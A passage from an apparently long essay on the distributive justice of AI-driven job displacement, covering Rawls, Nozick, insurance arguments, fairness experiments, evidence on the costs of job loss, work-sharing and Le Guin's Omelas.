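The society of a hundred people used to test the social welfare functions shows how much this matters. Dividing the wages paid in each kind of job by the number of people doing it gives the following incomes, where 1.00 is the average without AI:

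| Position | Income, no AI | Income, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of capital | 4.00 | 7.26 |
| Worker in a cognitive job | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Worker in another job | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Person without a job | depends on benefits | depends on benefits |

The lowest-paid kind of job pays 0.66 with AI, up from 0.57 without it. People without jobs are the worst off in both economies, and the government mostly determines what they receive. The scenario leaves about 5 of the 50 cognitive workers without jobs. Paying each of them 0.57, the lowest wage without AI, would take less than 3 of the 132.9 points the economy produces. That is about 2 percent of total income, compared with the 6 to 7 percent needed to compensate every worker who loses.

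The difference principle requires the government to keep raising the lowest incomes until higher taxes would shrink the economy so much that the people at the bottom also lost. Owners of capital gain 32.6 points in the scenario, so there would be a lot to tax. An economy with AI could therefore be far better by Rawls's standard than one without it if benefits were generous, but worse if they were meagre.

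The principle measures how bad the worst position is, but not how many people are in it. If jobless people received the same income in both economies, a rise in unemployment from 3.8 to 11.9 percent would not violate the principle, at least as far as income is concerned. This is a weakness when judging a technology whose main harm may be to push many more people into a bad position that already existed.

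The table also shows cognitive workers and other workers swapping places. Otsuka discusses a similar case, in which an economy could specialise in information technology, which rewards people who are good at mathematics, or in industry, which rewards people who are good with their hands. The group with the less useful talent gets $50,000, and the other gets $75,000. The difference principle ranks the two economies equally, because the worst-off have $50,000 in both. But a mechanic in the first economy could ask why he has to be among the worst-off when he would have been among the better-off in the second.

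Rawls replied to a similar challenge that "the least advantaged" means whoever is worst off under a given arrangement, not particular people. Otsuka thinks justice should also consider whether particular people are worse off than they could have been. By that standard, accountants have a complaint about AI, but cleaners and electricians would have a stronger one if society gave up AI for the accountants' sake. They would be at 0.57 without AI when they could have had 0.75 with it, while a cognitive worker who keeps her job in the scenario is at 0.66 with AI when she could have had 0.75 without it.

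### Insurance on equal terms

In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, Parr (2022) doubts that governments can use Rawls's difference principle to decide what to do about people who lose their jobs to machines. Losing a job means losing several primary goods, including income and a position of responsibility. Suppose a government can afford either higher unemployment benefits or more retraining. Benefits provide more income, while retraining helps people regain a position. To decide which does more for the worst-off, the government needs to know how much weight to give each good, but Rawls gave no formula for setting those weights, and better data would not supply them.

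The philosopher Martin O'Neill has suggested setting the weights by democratic vote. Parr sees the appeal but objects that voters can be wrong about the facts. A majority's choice may make a policy legitimate, but he finds it hard to believe that what justice requires could depend on voters' mistakes.

His alternative comes from Ronald Dworkin, the critic of Posner's wealth standard. Dworkin asked what insurance people would buy against bad luck if they could all buy it on equal terms. Everyone would have the same amount to spend, and insurers would have to offer everyone the same policies at the same prices. Buyers would know how common the misfortune was but not whether they were especially likely to suffer it. Buyers and insurers would also have good information about what each policy costs and does. A just society gives people at least the protection they would buy under these conditions.

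No real market works like this, because once people know that AI threatens accountants more than electricians, insurers will charge accountants more or refuse to cover them. Governments therefore have to estimate what insurance people would have bought and provide it through taxes and public programmes. They cannot do this separately for each person, so one option is to provide what the average buyer would have chosen.

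How much insurance people would buy depends on its price. Suppose an insurance policy pays $30,000 a year to anyone without a job, and workers share the cost equally. At 3.8 percent unemployment, the rate without AI, each worker pays about $1,200 a year. At 11.9 percent, the rate in the extreme scenario, each pays about $4,050. Many people would probably pay that to avoid being left with no income. Replacing a $90,000 salary would cost each worker three times as much, about $12,150, and far fewer would want to pay it. The insurance argument therefore supports a solid income for accountants who lose their jobs, but probably not their old salaries.

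Parr expects people to buy insurance that provides more than cash benefits. Most people want a job for reasons besides income, such as the company of colleagues or the chance to use a skill, so he thinks they would also choose retraining and economic policies that create jobs. Parr believes governments should not justify their policies by claiming that a life with paid work is better than one without it, because reasonable citizens disagree about this. The insurance argument avoids this problem by relying on what people themselves want to protect.

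He doubts that many people would choose taxes on automation, which reduce the risk of losing a job but also mean giving up cheaper goods and more pleasant work. He makes an exception for automation much faster than when he wrote. The extreme scenario may well qualify, although an insurance buyer would still have to weigh the tax against an economy a third larger.

Parr assumed that automation would hurt low- and medium-skilled workers most, but in the extreme scenario it also hurts many highly skilled ones. The argument still works because the imagined buyers don't know their occupations. Retraining may be more valuable in this scenario than Parr supposed, since wages in other jobs have risen by a third but displaced office workers have great trouble moving into those jobs.

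The buyers in Dworkin's hypothetical insurance market, like the people in Rawls's original position, don't know their own risks, but they keep their actual attitudes to risk. So Parr doesn't have to assume that they care only about the worst outcome, as Rawls's argument seems to require, or that they simply maximise an average. However, nobody can observe what people would have bought in a market that has never existed. Parr can safely predict that most people would want some income and some help finding work, but how much of each they would want is largely a guess.

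### Nozick and the rules of ownership

Robert Nozick rejected the project of choosing the best pattern of incomes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a distribution is just if people fairly acquired what they have, or received it from someone who was entitled to it and freely gave or sold it. In his view, justice requires correcting theft and fraud, but otherwise nobody is owed any particular share, however unequal the result.

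Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. The example starts with any distribution of income that the reader considers just. A million fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch Chamberlain play, and he receives $250,000. The distribution no longer fits the original pattern, but everyone involved only did what they wanted with their own money. Nozick concluded that a government can preserve a pattern only by constantly interfering with people's choices.

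AI companies could get rich in the same way. Suppose a million households each replace a $300-a-year accountant with a $30-a-year AI service. The accountants lose $300 million a year and the company receives $30 million. On Nozick's view, nobody has wronged the accountants. They were entitled to offer their services, but they had no right to their customers' money or future business. He also held that competitors don't owe a seller compensation for the business they take.

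Unlike the other standards, Nozick's theory explains why most people think it matters whether someone became poor because customers preferred another product or because a thief took her savings, even if she ends up with the same income. The theory can also count against an AI company. If the company had built its product with other people's property without their permission, it would owe them something, even if the product made everyone richer.

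Nozick also questioned whether the difference principle is a fair bargain. The less talented say that they will cooperate only if they get as much as possible. Nozick asked why this is acceptable when everyone would find the same demand outrageous from the more talented. Otsuka's discussion of the two children suggests that the two demands are not equivalent. The more talented would still be better off than everyone else after accepting the difference principle, while the less talented are already worse off and would lose even more by accepting the more talented's demand.

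A more general reply is that ownership depends on rules that people make. Gabriel quotes Rawls's statement that "the legally recognized forms of property" belong to the basic structure. Governments decide how long a patent lasts, whether a company needs permission to train AI on a book, and whether investors are personally liable for a company's debts. With different rules, the owners of AI would receive a different share of the income from it, even if every exchange were voluntary. We can't justify the rules by saying that people followed them, so we need another reason to prefer one set of rules to another. Their effect on the worst-off is an obvious candidate.

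Nozick would answer that some rights exist before any law, especially people's rights over their own bodies and work. This is plausible for a basketball player's earnings, and it gives some support to his comparison of taxing earnings to forced labour. It is much less plausible for income from data centres and software licences, which depends heavily on company and intellectual property law. Nearly all of the extra income in the extreme scenario goes to capital, so Nozick's strongest argument applies to only a small part of it.

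### What people choose

Rawls and Harsanyi made opposite predictions about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) tested these predictions in 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Before continuing, participants had to learn and pass a test on four principles: the highest minimum income, the highest average income, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor.

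In the main version, the students first chose principles individually in four practice rounds. They then drew slips from a bag that assigned them to income classes, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. Next, the group discussed which principle to adopt for a larger payment. Students could suggest their own principles, but they had to agree on one unanimously by secret ballot. If they agreed, the experimenters selected a distribution that fitted the principle and assigned each student to an income class at random. If they didn't, the experimenters selected any distribution at random.

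Of the 81 experimental groups that chose a principle, about three-quarters chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, ten chose the highest average alone, and only one chose the highest minimum. One student explained that maximising the average alone "gives everybody incentive, but it's like no protection". North American groups typically set the guaranteed minimum at about $10,000 to $11,000 a year, just above the poverty line used in the experiment. Polish groups set it at almost $20,000 on average.

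These results count against Rawls's claim that people behind the veil would choose the difference principle. The most popular choice was close to the combination Otsuka thinks a rational chooser would prefer. In the earlier example of three tax systems, a group that set the minimum at $30,000 would choose B. It would also prefer the extreme scenario to an economy without AI, as long as people who lost their jobs received the guaranteed minimum.

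The experiments only roughly approximated the veil of ignorance. Students knew their own talents and backgrounds, and the stakes were a few dollars rather than their prospects in life. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to address this by running some experiments with larger gaps between payments, some in which students could lose part of a $40 credit, and some that didn't mention justice. None of these exposed students to anything close to the risk of spending their whole lives in poverty.

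Other experiments measure what people consider fair when they have nothing to gain. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians to divide real earnings between pairs of online workers. One worker in each pair had received $6 and the other nothing, and participants could leave this split unchanged or transfer money from one to the other. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three situations, in which the $6 had gone to the winner of a lottery, to the more productive worker, or to a lottery winner who would lose $2 for every $1 the other worker received.

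Across all three situations, 63 percent of Norwegians divided the money equally, compared with 42 percent of Americans. About 32 percent of Americans transferred nothing, compared with 15 percent of Norwegians. Americans left an average inequality of 0.43 and Norwegians left 0.24, on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one worker gets everything).

In both countries, people accepted much more inequality when it came from productivity than when it came from luck. Making transfers expensive had almost no effect on how much inequality they accepted. These results suggest that many people would want to know why AI made someone rich or poor before deciding whether the result was fair. If an accountant loses her job because a new model happens to be good at tax returns, her loss looks more like bad luck than low productivity.

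*Fairness Across the World* (2026), a later study by Almås and a larger team, covered more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Here too, the source of inequality mattered much more than the cost of reducing it. But people in different countries disagreed about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The view that people deserve to keep what they earn through merit but not what they gain through luck was most common in the West.

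A popular choice isn't necessarily just. If popularity made a choice just, the same division of $6 could be fair in Norway and unfair in the United States, and slavery would be just in any society that approved of it. Choices made behind a veil of ignorance deserve more weight than an ordinary opinion poll because nobody can vote for their own advantage, but a group can still overlook a good argument or misjudge what poverty is like. The experiments are more useful for testing claims about what people would agree to and showing which policies they might support.

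### What language models choose

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how AI systems divide resources by having 20 large language models assign a series of questions to 12 smaller models of varying ability. They treated each assignment as a job opportunity for the model that received it. They measured fairness by how evenly the allocating model spread the assignments, and efficiency by the number of correct answers relative to cost.

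The 20 models scored between 0.415 and 0.637 on Shi and colleagues' fairness scale, where 1 means that every recipient gets the same number of tasks. Random assignment scored 0.817. The researchers call the models strongly utilitarian, but they use the word to mean favouring output over equal shares. A utilitarian would ask how much each recipient benefits from another task, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

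The models weren't especially good at maximising output either. The most efficient model scored 69, while a simple rule that gave tasks to the recipients with the best results so far scored 122. Another simple rule, which gave each task to the recipient with the fewest tasks so far, beat all 20 models on the benchmark's combined score for fairness and efficiency.

The models' behaviour also changed with their instructions. Threatening them with penalties for inequality raised the average fairness score of the ten models tested by 0.08. Asking for shorter answers made allocations less equal, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it could write only one sentence of explanation.

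Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked language models to judge their own share when four pirates divided ten pieces of treasure, and compared the answers with those of 150 people. The models applied stricter standards of fairness than people did. They were much more likely to accept a division when no pirate would rather have someone else's share. But when they could swap shares, they almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate and left them worse off, though some people did.

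## What losing a livelihood costs a person

In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would replace the pay that cognitive workers lose. Suppose one of them, an accountant, loses a job that paid $90,000, and the government sends her $90,000 a year until she retires. Measured by income alone, she has lost nothing. Many people in her position would say they had lost something, and whether they are right depends partly on what makes a life go well.

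### If the income is fully replaced

Hedonists think a life goes well when it contains a lot of pleasure and little suffering. On this view, the accountant is better off if she used to worry about deadlines and now enjoys her garden, and worse off if she lies awake feeling useless.

Preference theorists think that people are better off when they get what they want, even if it brings them no pleasure. If payments replace her salary, an accountant who worked only for the money has lost nothing, but one who hoped to run her own practice has lost something the payments can't buy. The theory is harder to defend when someone gives up that hope after a few years without work. If only her present wishes count, she is no longer worse off for having lost it.

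Other philosophers think that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. They often list friendship, knowledge and achievement. On this view, the accountant loses any of these goods that her job gave her, unless she finds them elsewhere. But the lists depend on the judgment of the philosophers who write them, and philosophers who like their own work may overrate what work does for other people.

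The theories can disagree even when nobody loses a job. Suppose the accountant's firm keeps her on out of kindness. She prepares accounts every day, but the firm uses the ones its AI system prepares, and she never finds out. She feels as good as before, so a hedonist sees no loss. But if she wanted her work to be useful, she is no longer getting what she wanted. On most objective-list theories, she has also lost some achievement, whatever she wanted.

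Amartya Sen's capability approach is concerned with what people are able to do and be. Sen called the things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life, her functionings. Her capabilities are the functionings she could choose to achieve. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but the person who is fasting has the option to eat. The accountant can no longer choose to practise her profession, but she can now spend her weekdays with her children without becoming poor. Whether she has more freedom overall depends on how much each option matters, and Sen deliberately left that to public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum did write a list of central capabilities, which includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others.

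Sen applied the approach to unemployment in the 1990s, when several Western European countries had jobless rates above 10 percent and fairly generous benefits. He argued that benefits could make up for most of the lost income, but that unemployment also harmed people's skills, confidence, health and relationships. Researchers can test whether unemployment has these effects.

### Earnings and health after a layoff

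Most people who lose a long-held job don't get their old income back. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) used earnings records from Pennsylvania to follow workers who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left while the firm was in distress. They compared these workers' earnings with those of similar workers who kept their jobs, much as one would compare the economy with a no-AI path. In the long run, the displaced workers earned about 25 percent less per year. Their losses began before they left and were large even for those who found new jobs in similar firms.

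Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) used US Social Security records to study men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs at larger firms. They added up 20 years of losses in earnings, giving less weight to later years. The average loss equaled 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone who earned $90,000 a year, that is about $126,000 or $252,000.

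Unemployment in the extreme scenario is 11.9 percent, higher than at any time in Davis and von Wachter's data. A recession is an imperfect comparison, since the economy in the scenario is booming and wages outside cognitive work are rising. But a steelworker laid off in a recession could hope that another mill would hire him when it ended, and an accountant whose occupation is shrinking has less reason to hope for a similar job. Research by Goldman Sachs, summarised by Whiteboard Advisors, found that workers displaced by new technologies had lower earnings and less secure jobs over the following decade than workers who were never displaced.

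Job loss also appears to shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the Pennsylvania records to death records and compared long-serving men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who didn't. In the year after the layoff, the displaced men died at a rate 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later, their death rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose about 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Because the men lost their jobs in mass layoffs, earlier illness is less likely to explain the difference.

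Men whose earnings fell more also had larger increases in mortality, so replacing their income might have prevented some of the deaths, though probably not all. Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen (2012) found higher mortality among men who lost their jobs when workplaces closed in Denmark, where benefits are much more generous than in the United States. The causes of death included suicide, alcohol-related disease and heart disease.

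All of these studies are about people with stable jobs, and several are only about men. Someone who often changes jobs would probably lose less.

### Unhappiness that lost income doesn't explain

Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed working-age German men over several years and compared each man's life satisfaction when he had a job with when he was unemployed. They compared each man with himself because unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs. Unemployment greatly reduced life satisfaction, and the lost income accounted for only a small part of the fall.

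Using US happiness surveys, David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald (2004) calculated that an unemployed man would need about $60,000 a year on top of his lost pay to be as happy as he would be with a job. The true amount is probably lower, because surveys measure income imprecisely and so tend to understate its effect on happiness. The extreme scenario would pass the compensation test even with the full figure. If we double it to allow for inflation and pay it to the roughly 14 million additional unemployed people, the total is about $1.7 trillion a year, while the economy's gain after depreciation is nearly $8 trillion. But a government that replaced only the lost pay would leave these people much worse off than before.

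In a German study, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no job. They suggest that people of working age feel they are supposed to have a job, and that retirement frees them from this expectation. If they are right, much of the harm of unemployment comes from society's expectation that people work, and would lessen if that expectation changed.

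Knabe and three colleagues (2010) asked employed and unemployed people to reconstruct the previous day and rate how they felt during each activity. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse than the employed during similar activities. But while the employed were at work, the unemployed were doing things that were more enjoyable than working, so the two groups felt about equally good on average over the day. A hedonist could conclude that the unemployed had lost little, while someone who cares about people's own judgement of their lives would conclude that they had lost a great deal.

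### Paid work compared with equal cash

An experiment can separate the effect of losing work from everything else that changes at the same time by giving some people a job and others the same money without one. Studies that follow people through unemployment can't fully do this. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran such an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and couldn't legally take jobs in Bangladesh, but the camp authorities allowed the researchers to offer them part-time work.

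The researchers randomly assigned blocks of the camps to three groups for eight weeks. Everyone answered a short weekly survey. Members of the work group also recorded what 15 of their neighbours were doing, about three days a week. They marked picture sheets four times a day, which took about two and a half hours per working day. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to improve services.

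| Group | Participants | Weekly pay | Change in wellbeing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 165 | 50 taka ($0.60) | baseline |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka ($5.30) | +0.06 |
| Work | 415 | about 450 taka | +0.21 |

The index combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability. The cash group's gain was too small to distinguish from zero, although 450 taka a week could at least double a refugee's consumption. People in the work group were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than those in the comparison group. They also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which would be hard to explain as an attempt to please the researchers.

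After the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week. About 70 percent were willing to work it without pay. About 55 percent chose to work unpaid even when they could instead earn 200 taka, about equal to the average refugee's savings, for answering a brief survey.

Hussam and colleagues also looked into why work helped. Workers who received a calendar of their shifts did no better than those who didn't, so a more structured week was probably not the main benefit. People who had been more idle beforehand didn't gain more either. The best evidence points to standing within the family. Men ranked their value to their families higher when they worked, but lower when they received only cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both groups, and most of the advantage of work over cash was among men.

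The experiment is good evidence that work can improve people's mental health apart from the pay, but much weaker evidence about how an American accountant would fare on a full replacement income. The refugees had few other ways to spend their time, and 78 percent of them were depressed at the start. Their employer was undemanding and the job lasted only two months. The accountant has more money, more freedom and more things to do, so she might miss work less. But she would lose a career she may have spent decades building, which could hurt her more than gaining a small job helped the refugees. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the size of the effect to other settings.

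### The case for cash and against jobs

Cash did help the refugees in one respect, since life satisfaction rose significantly in both the cash and work groups. Larger payments elsewhere have done more. Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro (2016) studied poor households in rural Kenya that a charity had randomly chosen to receive unconditional transfers. Recipients consumed more, acquired more assets and reported less stress and greater life satisfaction than households that received nothing.

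The results for richer countries are mixed. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, but the effects on their happiness and mental health were smaller. In a US experiment, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Sarah Miller and colleagues (2024) found that stress fell at first, but the improvement didn't last. These payments added to people's incomes, whereas the accountant's would only replace the income she had lost.

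Many people also dislike the time they spend at work. Alex Bryson and George MacKerron (2017) used a phone app to ask tens of thousands of people in Britain, at random moments, what they were doing and how happy they felt. Of 40 activities, paid work ranked above only being ill in bed. Someone who holds a dull or exhausting job only for the money could be much better off if AI did the job and they still received the income.

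The finding that the unemployed are unhappy is compatible with people disliking most of the hours they work. They can still value having a job, for instance because their families respect them for it. People therefore differ a great deal in how much they lose when they lose an occupation, and a flat payment would leave some better off and others far short of what they had.

### How much displacement AI has caused so far

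Researchers disagree about how far AI has already affected employment. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied data on millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP and found no sign of job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

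Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. The 19 percent is the relative gap between them (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. Firms mostly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks.

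Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

Evidence on new graduates points in the same direction. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates had usually taken before ChatGPT appeared. According to the US Census Bureau's summary of the paper, the most exposed graduates' initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

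A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US suggests that the problem is broader. According to Irwin and Brown's (2026) account of it in *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The researchers attribute the gap to people firms never hired, though they say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The size of such a gap depends heavily on the choice of industries and trend line. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, estimates that one broad group of office industries is about 3 million jobs below its trend.

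Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory found unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks Anthropic's model Claude often automates than among other workers. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in this result, but its chief executive has repeatedly warned of the opposite.

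McCrory's finding conflicts less with the others than it first appears to. US statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never found a first job as an accountant doesn't count as an unemployed accountant, so a comparison of unemployment between occupations can leave her out. McCrory acknowledges that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has weakened.

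Studies from other countries are similarly divided. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to explain the weak job market for college graduates.

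The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. That use may grow, however, and Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in which two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI in early 2026. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

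If AI has harmed workers so far, it has mostly harmed people at the start of their careers. The studies of mass layoffs may not apply well to them, since they have no long-held job to lose. People who graduate during a recession are a closer comparison. Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession initially earned about 9 percent less, and that the loss faded over ten years. They recovered partly by moving to better employers as the economy improved. Young people today may find that harder if AI keeps doing the routine tasks that beginners used to learn from.

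### The same hours, divided differently

A fall in the demand for work doesn't have to leave anyone unemployed. In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Alex Tabarrok's argument that most people would call it a catastrophe if AI caused 40 percent unemployment, but would be delighted if it led to a three-day working week. Yet the total number of hours worked is the same whether 60 percent of people work full time or everyone works 60 percent of the time.

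The arithmetic is right, but the two outcomes differ in who bears the loss. In the extreme scenario, about 47 of every 100 people in the labour force keep cognitive jobs at pay 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and about 8 more are out of work than would have been without AI. If all 55 shared the available hours equally, a 40-hour week would become a week of about 34 hours, and each person would earn about 24 percent less than without AI. Their combined income from work would be the same, but nobody would lose their entire wage or have to live with the effects of long-term unemployment.

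Sharing the hours could also preserve most of what people get from having a job. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) followed more than 70,000 people in Britain and found that moving from unemployment into as little as eight hours of paid work a week was associated with a substantial improvement in mental health. Working more than eight hours had no clear further benefit. People who find such jobs may already be recovering for other reasons, so the effect could be smaller than it looks. But if the finding is even roughly right, splitting one full-time job among several people could protect the mental health of all of them.

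Tabarrok points out that working hours have fallen before without a matching rise in unemployment. The average in the United States went from nearly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 to about 1,800 today. But that change took about 150 years, and hourly wages grew enormously, so people could work less and still earn more. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers would be asked to accept fewer hours at a lower hourly wage within a few years.

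Employers would also have to agree to shorter hours. Lichtenberg found that companies were mostly using the time AI saves to get more work done. One technology executive told him that AI had cut an eight-hour task to two, and that he could now get 20 hours' worth of work instead. An employer may also prefer one experienced full-time worker to two part-time ones, because training and health insurance cost about as much for a part-time worker as for a full-time one. Tabarrok wants governments to add public holidays, but a government would probably need stronger measures to turn mass unemployment into shorter hours.

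### Dividing the work that remains

If work becomes scarce, a society has to decide how to divide work's benefits and burdens. In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns consider a distant future in which machines do most paid and unpaid work. They define work as activity that meets other people's needs, which includes raising a child but not going for a jog.

They examine five benefits of work: income, developing one's abilities, community, meaning and contributing to society. They argue that people could get the first four in other ways if something like a basic income supported them. An athlete can develop her abilities even if robots play better, and friends or religious groups can provide community. The fifth is different because they define work as contributing to society. Friends could build a house together for fun, but if robots would provide a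 house to anyone who needed one, the project would be no more necessary to society than a round of golf.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns doubt that this would be a serious loss. People now base some of their self-respect on contributing because society depends on everyone doing their part. If society no longer depended on their contributions, they argue, people could base their self-respect on something else. The German finding about retirement gives this some support, since people felt better once nobody expected them to work.

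That reasoning doesn't apply to the extreme scenario for 2030, in which about 88 percent of the labour force still has a job. The accountant would be out of work while most of her neighbours still worked and thought people her age should. Losing a job in a partly automated economy could therefore be worse than never needing one in a fully automated economy. This is a reason to share the remaining work, even if a world without work would be a good one.

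Some burdens of work would shrink as machines took over dangerous and dirty jobs. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns note that Black and Hispanic workers in the United States are 39 and 27 percent more likely than white workers to be injured at work, so automating such jobs would also reduce this racial inequality. In the extreme scenario, workers get little of this relief, because AI takes over desk work and leaves mining and construction to people.

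Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect care work to remain even in their distant future. Machines may learn to feed and wash people, but the authors argue that children and elderly people also need someone who actually cares about them, and that machines can't feel the necessary emotions. That may not always be true. If it stays true, women would probably do most of the remaining work while men enjoyed their leisure. The authors argue that more free time alone wouldn't change this, and cite figures showing that stay-at-home fathers spend 19 hours a week on childcare, while their partners, who also have paid jobs, spend 21.

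They suggest that the state could require everyone to do a fair share of care work, perhaps as a form of civilian service. This would limit people's free choice of occupation, but they think it is unreasonable to want to receive care without providing any. They concede that some people might get carers who are bad at the job or uninterested in it. Higher pay would be a gentler way to attract carers, and wages in jobs such as home care would rise by about a third in the extreme scenario. But most care within families is unpaid, so the women who provide it would not get that raise.

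## Harming a few for the benefit of many

People who lose their livelihoods to AI can object that nobody had the right to harm them for other people's benefit. Philosophers often discuss this kind of objection using Ursula K. Le Guin's short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973).

Omelas is a beautiful city whose people are happy, intelligent and kind. But in a locked basement room, a child of nearly ten sits in its own filth, underfed and terrified. The city's friendships, harvests and even good weather depend on the child's misery, and one kind word to the child would break the arrangement. The people of Omelas learn this between the ages of eight and twelve. They are horrified, but most come to accept it, while a few walk out of the city alone and never return.

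Le Guin credited the idea to the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), James imagined millions of people being permanently happy on condition that one "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" suffers lonely torture. He thought we would immediately feel that accepting such a bargain would be hideous. He used the example to argue a point about psychology, that some moral feelings don't come from associating things with pleasure and pain, rather than to prove that the bargain is wrong.

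Fyodor Dostoevsky had used a similar case in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan asks his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, whether he would torture one small child to death to make all of humanity happy. Alyosha says he wouldn't. Ivan is arguing against the religious idea that some future harmony could justify the suffering of children. Le Guin had read the novel when she was young but said she had forgotten this passage.

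### Rival readings of Omelas

Readers most often take the story as an attack on utilitarianism. In *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas"*, Case explains that if locking up the child makes people happier overall, a utilitarian has to call it right, and some people think this shows that utilitarianism is false. Immanuel Kant would have condemned the arrangement because it treats the child as a mere instrument. But Case points out that most people accept vaccination programmes that will predictably harm a few of those vaccinated, so anyone who condemns Omelas needs to explain why vaccination is different.

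The story can also be read as being about complicity. People in rich countries hear on the news about suffering that their own comfort may depend on, and then change the channel. On this reading, leaving the city isn't clearly admirable, since the child stays in the basement.

A less common reading starts from the narrator, who keeps worrying that nobody will believe in a happy city and complains of a habit of thinking "Only pain is intellectual, only evil interesting." She introduces the child only after supposing that the reader still doesn't believe her, then asks whether the people now seem more credible. The child may therefore show that we can't imagine happiness without someone suffering for it. This would explain why Le Guin never says how the child's misery produces good harvests. This reading is compatible with the attack on utilitarianism and is a useful warning against assuming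 that a great benefit must have victims.

In *‘[T]hey, Like the Child, Are Not Free’*, Firenze defends the people who stay. He argues that nobody can live without imposing on others, and that those who leave are trying to escape this fact without doing anything for the child. Those who stay know that their happiness depends on the child's suffering, which makes them gentler with their own children, and only they could end the arrangement. Firenze accepts that freeing the child may be the most moral choice. His defence would be stronger if anyone in the story were working towards that, since kindness to other children does not help the one in the basement.

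### Separate persons

A person who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid more pain later. John Rawls thought that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person. He objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In Omelas, the child suffers for other people's benefit and gets nothing in return. Nozick argued similarly that there is no social being that makes a sacrifice for its own good, only different people with their own lives.

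Utilitarians can reply that they know people are separate. They claim only that more happiness is better than less, not that the citizens' happiness compensates the child. They can add that each citizen is also a separate person, whose happiness would end if someone freed the child.

This reply shows that separateness by itself doesn't settle whose interests should give way. Rawls and Nozick drew almost opposite conclusions from separateness, since Rawls's theory may require large transfers of income and Nozick's forbids them. The argument does establish that a large total gain isn't an answer to someone who asks why she in particular should bear the loss.

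### Whether the numbers count

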